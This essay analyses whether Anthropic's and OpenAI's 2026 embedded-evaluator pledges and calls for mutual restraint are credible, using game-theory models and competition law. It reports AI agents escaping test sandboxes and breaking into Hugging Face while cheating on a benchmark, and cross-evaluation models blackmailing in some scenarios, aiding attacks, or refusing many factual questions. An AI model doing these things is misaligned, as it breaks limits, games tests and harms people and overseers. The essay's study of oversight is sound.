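How much the gap between honesty and safety matters depends on what the receiver needs to know. A hospital choosing an AI system needs to know whether it is safe to use. A rival that has agreed to pause training if its competitor does the same mainly needs to know whether the competitor has paused. Auditors can check that from computing records without settling how to measure alignment. But the competitor could be training a model in secret, and Brundage and colleagues don't expect auditors to detect that reliably below AAL-3.

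## What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI offered to embed outside evaluators in 2026?

Anthropic made its offer after a summer in which AI systems repeatedly escaped their tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and got into the systems of real organisations. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two outside testing partners had also seen models act beyond the boundaries of a test. Such tests sometimes involve deliberately lowering a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Developers therefore had new reasons to want outside inspectors, but also to worry about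 what might go wrong during inspections.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack before anyone had promised embedded evaluators. Reuters reported that the two nonprofits planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI removed nonpublic information from their report, and the nonprofits changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

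The evaluators also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. OpenAI benefited from this without threatening them, because evaluators depend on developers for future invitations.

### The pledges of September

The wording of Amodei's 12 September offer sets the standard for judging whether Anthropic was sincere. He promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, since a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors. He also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters.

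KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts that Altman made his own promise the same day. Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". It wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing. It also wanted assessors to control their own findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, while developers could still protect sensitive information.

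Agreeing on the scope in advance is often good practice, but it can make an evaluator's access less like an employee's. An employee who finds something odd can usually look into it, while an evaluator with an agreed scope may have to ask the company for permission and so reveal what they suspect.

### Faculty and the open letter

On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty would look for ways to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, the deal wasn't exclusive, and Anthropic would bring in other evaluators while Accenture would do similar work for other developers.

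Accenture and Anthropic had run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

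Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter that September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also said that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, which seems to rule out Accenture. In October Anthropic published its own test of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass that test because it is too large to depend on one client, but it would still have a reason to please its client.

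Anthropic's choice of Accenture is only weak evidence against its sincerity. An insincere company would prefer a friendly evaluator, but a sincere one that wanted to start within a week would also have turned to a large firm it already had contracts with, because the alternatives were tiny. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as among a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that had received little attention from the industry two months earlier. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was money and that nobody had worked out who would pay for the evaluations.

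METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for its risk assessments, including its work on the Hugging Face attack, which removes fees as a source of pressure. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use. Because it takes no payment, METR has to find other donors for work that several very rich companies want done.

### Who controls what the evaluators publish?

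Two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from also working at another.

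An honest company would have these fears too, so we can't infer much about sincerity from the proposed precautions. But they would make an audit worse. An engineer is less likely to admit to skipping a safety check while a colleague sits in the room taking notes. An evaluator restricted to one company can't compare it directly with another, and has more to lose if the relationship ends.

The demand for editorial control is more serious, because Amodei had said about three weeks earlier that evaluators should publish without it. If the sources are right, Anthropic was trying to change one of the main terms of its offer after evaluators had accepted it. In the earlier worked example, an insincere developer escapes an audit with little loss by haggling in this way. But a company's lawyers might also make such a demand if they first read the promise after the chief executive had published it.

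By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person familiar with them. Reuters published its story the following week, so the story can't have caused the change, though the companies may have known that reporters were asking questions.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information. Evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

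Neither reply contradicts the story outright. Anthropic's answer does not rule out that some discussions fit the description. OpenAI's answer depends on who decides what is confidential, and Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

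### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation.

Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to that contact. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired because he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property,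 which he denied, and he called the stated reasons for the firings a pretext.

OpenAI denied that the three researchers' dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The Wall Street Journal had reported an allegation that they shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noted that the company didn't say whether it had told the three what the further misconduct was.

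Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same secrets again, and any company would act against an employee who gave away its intellectual property. But a company can also easily claim to have damning evidence that it can't show anyone.

The dismissals probably made evaluations of OpenAI less informative, whichever account is true. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators need employees to tell them which records to ask for, so they are less likely to detect problems when employees are afraid, even if OpenAI never intended that fear. A sincere developer could publish a rule stating exactly what its staff may tell evaluators, and promise not to punish anyone who follows it.

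### What METR received from Anthropic

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic couldn't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it could require narrowly defined redactions. METR could publicly question these redactions without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

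These terms came close to the September pledge. They look nearer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 on the assurance levels described earlier. The day before, METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about any limits on access.

Anthropic's work with its other evaluators, including Faculty, was at an early stage, and they had less access and weaker publication rights. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needed the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. So the evaluator that Anthropic doesn't pay had more freedom than the one it pays, which is more reassuring than the reverse.

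However, the tiers give an insincere developer a way to filter its evaluators. If a new evaluator must finish a review under the company's control before it can publish freely, the company can promote those that write agreeable reports and not promote the others. A receiver could check for this by looking at whether any of the evaluators Anthropic promotes had criticised it first.

### The first reports

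METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November. For the first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

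The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment covered three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Both details would interest a competitor, and the information about the models would also help outsiders notice if a later report left something out.

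METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that the company had set for itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' work. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line its own policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

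Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up.

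McCandlish also said that this work had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. The redaction rights seem to have differed as well. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the November documents, while the October terms allow only narrowly defined redactions. To judge whether Anthropic is keeping its pledge, a receiver therefore needs to see a report written under the October terms. Still, Anthropic could probably have removed much more from the November documents than it did, and it let METR publish the conclusion about the early-warning threshold.

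### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations would get some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, such as source code, training data and copies of models saved during training. California had sued OpenAI over its safety practices the same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The terms of the agreements matter more than the announcement, which is weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity because any company would have wanted good news about safety that week.

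Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each group will do:

- Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
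- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo seems to have got much of the design it wanted. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lists four claims to assess, including that models haven't tried to subvert the company during internal use. Apollo had also warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

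OpenAI acknowledged that the alignment assessment was narrower in scope than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still depended on an agreement about its scope. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't cut METR off, so the worst version of that prediction was wrong.

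Zvi thinks the four projects are valuable but don't fulfil Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. OpenAI linked the agreements to the vaguer White House accord and didn't mention what Altman had said on 12 September. The three dismissed researchers thought OpenAI was retreating from his promise. Balesni added that in his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

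OpenAI could reply that this is only the first phase. It plans further engagements, including a longer one with Transluce in early 2027. By the definition used here, OpenAI's conduct in November counts against its sincerity about the September promise, but OpenAI may be entirely sincere about its smaller November offer.

### What would each term cost an insincere developer?

| Term | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with its assessors |
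|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk teams, but no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Material chosen for each project, no Slack |
| Control of findings | No veto, narrow redactions | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Saying what is missing | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
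| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none |

Employee-like access is the riskiest term for an insincere developer, because evaluators may find records that nobody thought to hide. The developer avoids most of that risk if it chooses the records or agrees on a narrow question in advance. For example, a company that was breaking its release rules could safely invite experts to study a single training run. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture is a smaller gap, but it could still matter because some designs may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, the problem Korbak said he had been warning OpenAI about.

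Auditors' editorial independence determines whether detection leads to any penalty. In the worked example, an insincere developer lost 20 when auditors caught it, but it would lose almost nothing if it could keep their findings private. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has an unusual weakness: Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account is sometimes the only evidence that a manager ignored a warning.

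Letting evaluators say what has been redacted does very little harm to a sincere developer, and it stops an insincere one from removing evidence unnoticed. A redaction, like a refused offer, is only weak evidence of insincerity, but a redaction that the evaluator objected to is stronger evidence. The right to object publicly is therefore more valuable than the right to disclose that something was removed.

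A longer assessment gives evaluators more chances to find a problem. Suppose evaluators have a 5% chance each month of catching an insincere developer. Over four months the chance is about 19%, which is below the 30% needed to deter an insincere developer in the original example. It passes 30% after seven months and reaches about 71% after two years. Ongoing access is therefore much more likely than a pilot to catch an insincere developer, as long as the company can't quietly end it. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, so its survival would depend mainly on how embarrassing it would be to cancel.

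Funding matters mainly because it gives the funder influence over the evaluator, so an insincere developer would rather pay its evaluator directly than contribute to a pool that somebody else controls. Anthropic deserves credit for saying that pooled funding would be better, but paying into such a pool would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

### The coming share listing

The least flattering explanation is that Anthropic made its offer because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars, in what could be major listings. Investors might pay more for a company that seems less likely to cause a disaster or provoke strict regulation. This explanation fits the timing and the choice of Accenture, which large investors and customers already know.

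But a listing also increases what a developer loses if it gets caught. In the worked example, an insincere developer that valued trust at 16 would give up on an audit only if the chance of detection reached 60%. If a listing raises the value of trust to 16 but also doubles the loss from exposure, from 20 to 40, the threshold falls back to 30%. An insincere company would want embedded evaluators just before a listing only if it was confident that they wouldn't find much or couldn't publish what they found.

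The November reports don't settle which explanation is better. They embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower progress while the company was speeding up. But investors may have been pleased to read that its models were improving twice as fast as before. The finding about the early-warning threshold is better evidence of real exposure, because critics can use it to argue that Anthropic was slow to recognise a danger, and it has no obvious appeal to shareholders. The METR project also offers slight evidence of sincerity, since it began in August, before the pledge and the attention that came with it, although companies plan share listings many months ahead.

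Both explanations could easily be true, since a developer with commercial motives can still keep to the agreed terms. The listing matters more for how long the arrangement will last, because some of the commercial benefit disappears once investors have bought the shares. If METR publishes something damaging after that and keeps its access, the share-listing explanation will look much weaker.

In his November essay, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation. A company that only wanted help with its listing would have little reason to ask for a duty that continued afterwards, unless it expected the duty to burden its rivals more. But by the time Amodei made the request, President Trump had already praised the industry's "self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. Asking for a law under those conditions is much like making an offer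 that is likely to be rejected, because Anthropic could expect to get credit for the proposal long before it had to comply with it.

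## How do rival developers read offers of joint testing and mutual restraint?

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a promise of restraint can be worthless as evidence even when both sides would do best by holding back together. With two developers as the players, his game has these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B restrains | B races |
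|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If A is sure that B will restrain, A should restrain too, because its payoff is then 9 instead of 8. If A is sure that B will race, A should race, because its payoff is then 7 instead of 0. Mutual restraint is better for both than mutual racing, but restraining is risky, so A should do it only if it is at least 87.5% confident that B will too.

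Suppose B announces that it will restrain. If B means it, B wants A to restrain too, because B then gets 9 instead of 0. If B secretly plans to race, it still wants A to restrain, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. B would make the same announcement either way, so A should be no more confident than before that B will restrain.

Developers have made statements very similar to B's. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By Aumann's reasoning, a chief executive who intended to race could have given either answer.

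### Why talk sometimes works anyway

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help in practice. If B expects A to believe its announcement, B expects A to restrain, so B does best by restraining too. A successful lie would earn B only 8, while keeping its word would earn 9. The announcement is suspect only if B doubts that A will believe it, because B may then race to protect itself while still hoping that A restrains. Talk is therefore least reliable between companies that already distrust each other, though these companies need it most.

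*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's claim by letting one player send the other a message. Without messages, players cooperated 35% of the time. When the sender wrote the message before choosing what to do, players cooperated 94% of the time after a message announcing cooperation. When the sender chose first, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no message.

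This suggests that a rival should ask when a developer made its plans. A pledge to slow down is more believable if the developer makes it before reserving computing power for its next training run. Outsiders usually can't see when that happens, though, so they may not know which of Charness's two situations they are in.

*When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* reports experiments that give Aumann's argument more support. Talk again moved players towards the better outcome, but it helped less when each player strictly preferred the other to cooperate, whatever it planned to do itself. Developers have a similar incentive, since each would like its rivals to slow down whether or not it does so itself. Laboratory players also lose only a few dollars if a message misleads them, while a developer could lose its business, so I'd be wary of applying the 94% figure to developers.

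A more basic worry is that some developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses that name. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 8 to 10 turns Aumann's game into a prisoner's dilemma. A developer might well see its choices this way if it thinks the danger is small or the prize for winning is enormous. It would still tell everyone that it favoured mutual restraint, so its rivals can't learn from that statement which game it thinks it is playing.

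### What changes when rivals can watch each other

Developers act over months and may find out in time to respond that a rival is racing, whereas Aumann's players choose once, without seeing what the other is doing. If A would notice early enough to get a payoff of 5 instead of 0, it needs to be only about 67% confident in B's restraint, down from 87.5%.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each advance a technology until deciding to stop for good. Progress by the leading firm risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. After stopping, a firm still earns from what it has already built. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if its rival also stops.

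If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where it would be content to stop if its rival's technology were frozen, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. When news travels slowly, a firm that stops may lose too much ground before its rival finds out, so both may race forever and make the disaster certain.

They then suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. In a version of the model where the danger is already high enough for both firms to want a mutual stop, the outcome depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is reasonable:

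- With low trust, the firms always race to disaster.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
- With high trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring doesn't always help at intermediate levels of trust. Each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. Faster detection can therefore make it unstable for both firms to stop immediately. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

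Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, took a simpler lesson from the paper. In *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), he wrote that any slowdown would require companies to share information about their progress, and would require tools to verify that information. That is probably the right goal, but a partial system could fall short. Quarterly progress reports, for example, might encourage each company to wait for the others' reports, yet arrive too late to make it safe for any company to stop first.

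*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers firms that slow down instead of stopping. Each keeps to an agreed pace, but races if it discovers that the other has gone faster. The fear of starting a race discourages cheating, but a firm that cheats keeps the lead it built before being caught. If the agreed pace is a fraction *g* of full speed and detection takes a time *L*, that lead is *L*(1 − *g*). A developer that secretly runs at full speed for six months while its rival runs at half speed gains three months of full-speed work. By Amodei's estimate, the leading US companies are close enough that this could be about as large as the whole gap between them.

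### The 2025 cross-evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic ran the best-known test of cooperation between rivals in the summer of 2025, when each used its internal safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and a companion report (OpenAI, 2025) covers OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models.

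| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting manipulation, false statements, scheming |
| Better results | o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's own models | Claude did very well at keeping secrets and following the operator's rules over a user's |
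| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude was easier to manipulate than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of factual questions in some tests |

Both companies loosened some safety filters outside the models that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic then used an AI agent to generate thousands of simulated conversations. In these, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks and making drugs and bombs, often after a simple direct request. Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but found worrying behaviour in all of them. In one set of fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

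Anthropic doesn't seem to have been lenient with OpenAI's models, but it also praised them. It wrote that o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models or better overall, which a company that only wanted to win customers would have had little reason to publish. OpenAI likewise reported that Claude performed best of the tested models when users tried to override an operator's instructions.

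The numbers are less reliable than those admissions. Anthropic ran the OpenAI models through text-based software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. In one of its tests, OpenAI replayed attacks that its testers had originally developed against OpenAI's models, so Claude's strong result was partly to be expected. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

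### What did the exchange cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI tested only models that were already available to paying customers through an API, and Anthropic couldn't use tests that needed access to a model's private reasoning. A developer can test a competitor's public models without an invitation. Anthropic had already tested OpenAI models in a separate study of blackmail and similar behaviour, and in October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source testing tool, together with results for 14 models from several developers.

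The invitation added looser filters, some help with the testing and a joint publication date. OpenAI found the evaluations "overall straightforward to run", but Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that direct coordination demanded "substantial logistical investment". They expected such coordination to remain a small part of the company's safety testing and thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use might work better on a large scale.

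Timing also limited the embarrassment. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 early in August, so when the report appeared, the company could say that its newer model had reduced several of the problems. The companies had also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. An insincere developer could have accepted these terms without much fear, because the tests covered behaviour that customers could already see and did not cover its internal models, records or decisions.

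Still, neither company could dictate the other's tests, and OpenAI took a real risk in letting a competitor publish examples of its models assisting with mass violence. Both companies followed through, which is decent evidence that they would carry out similarly limited offers. It is much weaker evidence that either would let a competitor test an unreleased model.

Anthropic's cooperation with OpenAI that summer had limits. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to its models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its programming tool, Claude Code, before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

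Anthropic had kept the part of the access that its safety offer concerned, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy. But a researcher who asks Claude to write a difficult program may be measuring a danger or finding out how far ahead a competitor is. The company that owns the model has to guess which, and may cut off access by mistake. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the joint tests. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, he thought such collaboration was becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage.

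### When a warning looks like a tactic

A developer that finds something alarming in its own research might share it to persuade its rivals to slow down. Its rivals would have good reason to be suspicious, because a company gains from scaring its competitors into slowing down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines this problem with two AI companies. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

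The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after the conditions that put it there have changed. Each company fears losing its place in the race, so it waits for too high a level of risk before acting. Suppose a company with no rivals would begin the safety project once it estimated the risk at 10%, but in a race it waits for 40%. If a compelling warning raises both companies' estimates from 5% to 30%, neither begins the project, even though both may believe the warning.

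The second result is that companies can make rivals trust shared evidence less by sharing only their most frightening evidence. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a serious danger at 20%. A test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If a company runs one test and always reports the outcome, an alarming result should raise the rival's estimate to 60%. If the company instead runs ten independent tests and shares only the worst result, it will have something alarming to share about 65% of the time even when there is no danger. The same alarming result should raise the rival's estimate to only about 28%.

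A company can weaken a true warning by making it more dramatic. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. For example, the company could share the complete set of tests, including the dull ones, in a form the rival can run on its own models.

The details that would convince a rival may also help it compete. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November reports on these grounds. A rival that wanted to know whether AI research was accelerating could therefore see METR's conclusion but not much of the reason for it, and might reasonably suspect that the leader was exaggerating. A shared evaluator could help if both companies trusted it, but relying on its judgement would give the rival weaker assurance than checking the evidence directly.

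An accident that everybody can see is harder to dismiss as a tactic, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't change the race much by itself. Each company might raise its estimate of the danger and still face the same pressure to arrive first. The race could even speed up if each believed its own odds were better than its rival's. In that model, a disaster matters only if it leads governments or the companies to change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for harm. Better evidence can help in the early-warning model, but both models predict that a company can agree with a warning and keep racing.

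### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety.

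The promise would have removed much of a rival's reason to rush if the rival could have relied on it. A careful developer in the lead could have slowed down at the most dangerous stage without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. In Aumann's game, this would be a promise from B to hold back once A was close to winning, and A would only have to worry about whether B would keep it.

The terms of OpenAI's charter make it hard to know whether the company would assist a competitor. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter doesn't name anyone who would estimate that chance or decide which projects share the right values. OpenAI could refuse to help by saying that the competitor's safety work was inadequate, that the competitor's chance of success was only 40%, or that OpenAI was itself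 in the lead. If OpenAI were about to lose the biggest prize in its industry, it would have strong reasons to believe all three.

The trigger for the promise in OpenAI's charter was also remote in 2018. OpenAI could attract researchers and goodwill immediately with a promise it might not have to consider keeping for many years, and an insincere company could have made the same promise. This doesn't show that the charter's drafters were insincere. As with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, they may have sincerely made an offer that their successors wouldn't carry out.

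It is unclear whether the clause promising that OpenAI would step aside still applies. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles to guide OpenAI's work but contains no such promise. The closest passage says that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding further. Temporary collaboration is a much smaller commitment than ending competition, and the passage does not specify what would trigger it.

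Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman's text doesn't say this, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June. But in a policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. A rival would be unwise to count on a promise that the company has neither repeated nor openly withdrawn.

Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. OpenAI could easily clear this up by saying whether the clause still applies and, if it doesn't, why. Withdrawing it openly would lose the company some goodwill, but would make its remaining promises more believable than letting the clause lapse without comment.

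### Matching words and matching acts

Musk endorsed Amodei's September call for pacing, but a company that intended to race would also want everyone else to hold back, so by Aumann's reasoning the endorsement is weak evidence that xAI would slow down. OpenAI went beyond agreeing and signed up evaluators in November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

Anthropic also acted by delaying training. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it went first, although only for six weeks. A rival that believed the announcement could have reciprocated or used the time to catch up. If the rival had continued at full speed, it would have gained up to six weeks on the delayed training.

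When a developer delays a training run and a rival stays silent, the silence is hard to interpret. The rival may be taking advantage of the delay, may doubt that it happened, or may have postponed a training run of its own without announcing it. Other companies see a new model only once it is finished, usually months after training starts, so they can't tell from the product whether its developer waited.

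Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research gives rivals a better opportunity to respond in kind. Another developer could adopt the same rule for its next model and risk only a two-week delay. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm that both had waited, without showing either company the other's records. The two companies would have to ask it to do so, because this would go beyond its November agreement with OpenAI. If a rival praised pacing but turned down such a small, checkable step, Anthropic would have good reason to discount the praise.

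### How competition law limits agreements on pace

Rival AI developers that agree to delay their next generation of models may be breaking American or European Union competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. European Union law is more explicit, listing agreements that limit or control "technical development" among those it prohibits.

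Regulators have pursued agreements between rivals to hold back technology before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. AI developers would say that, unlike the carmakers, they wanted to slow down technology that endangered the public. But a regulator would have to decide whether to believe them, because companies also profit when they agree to spend less on competing.

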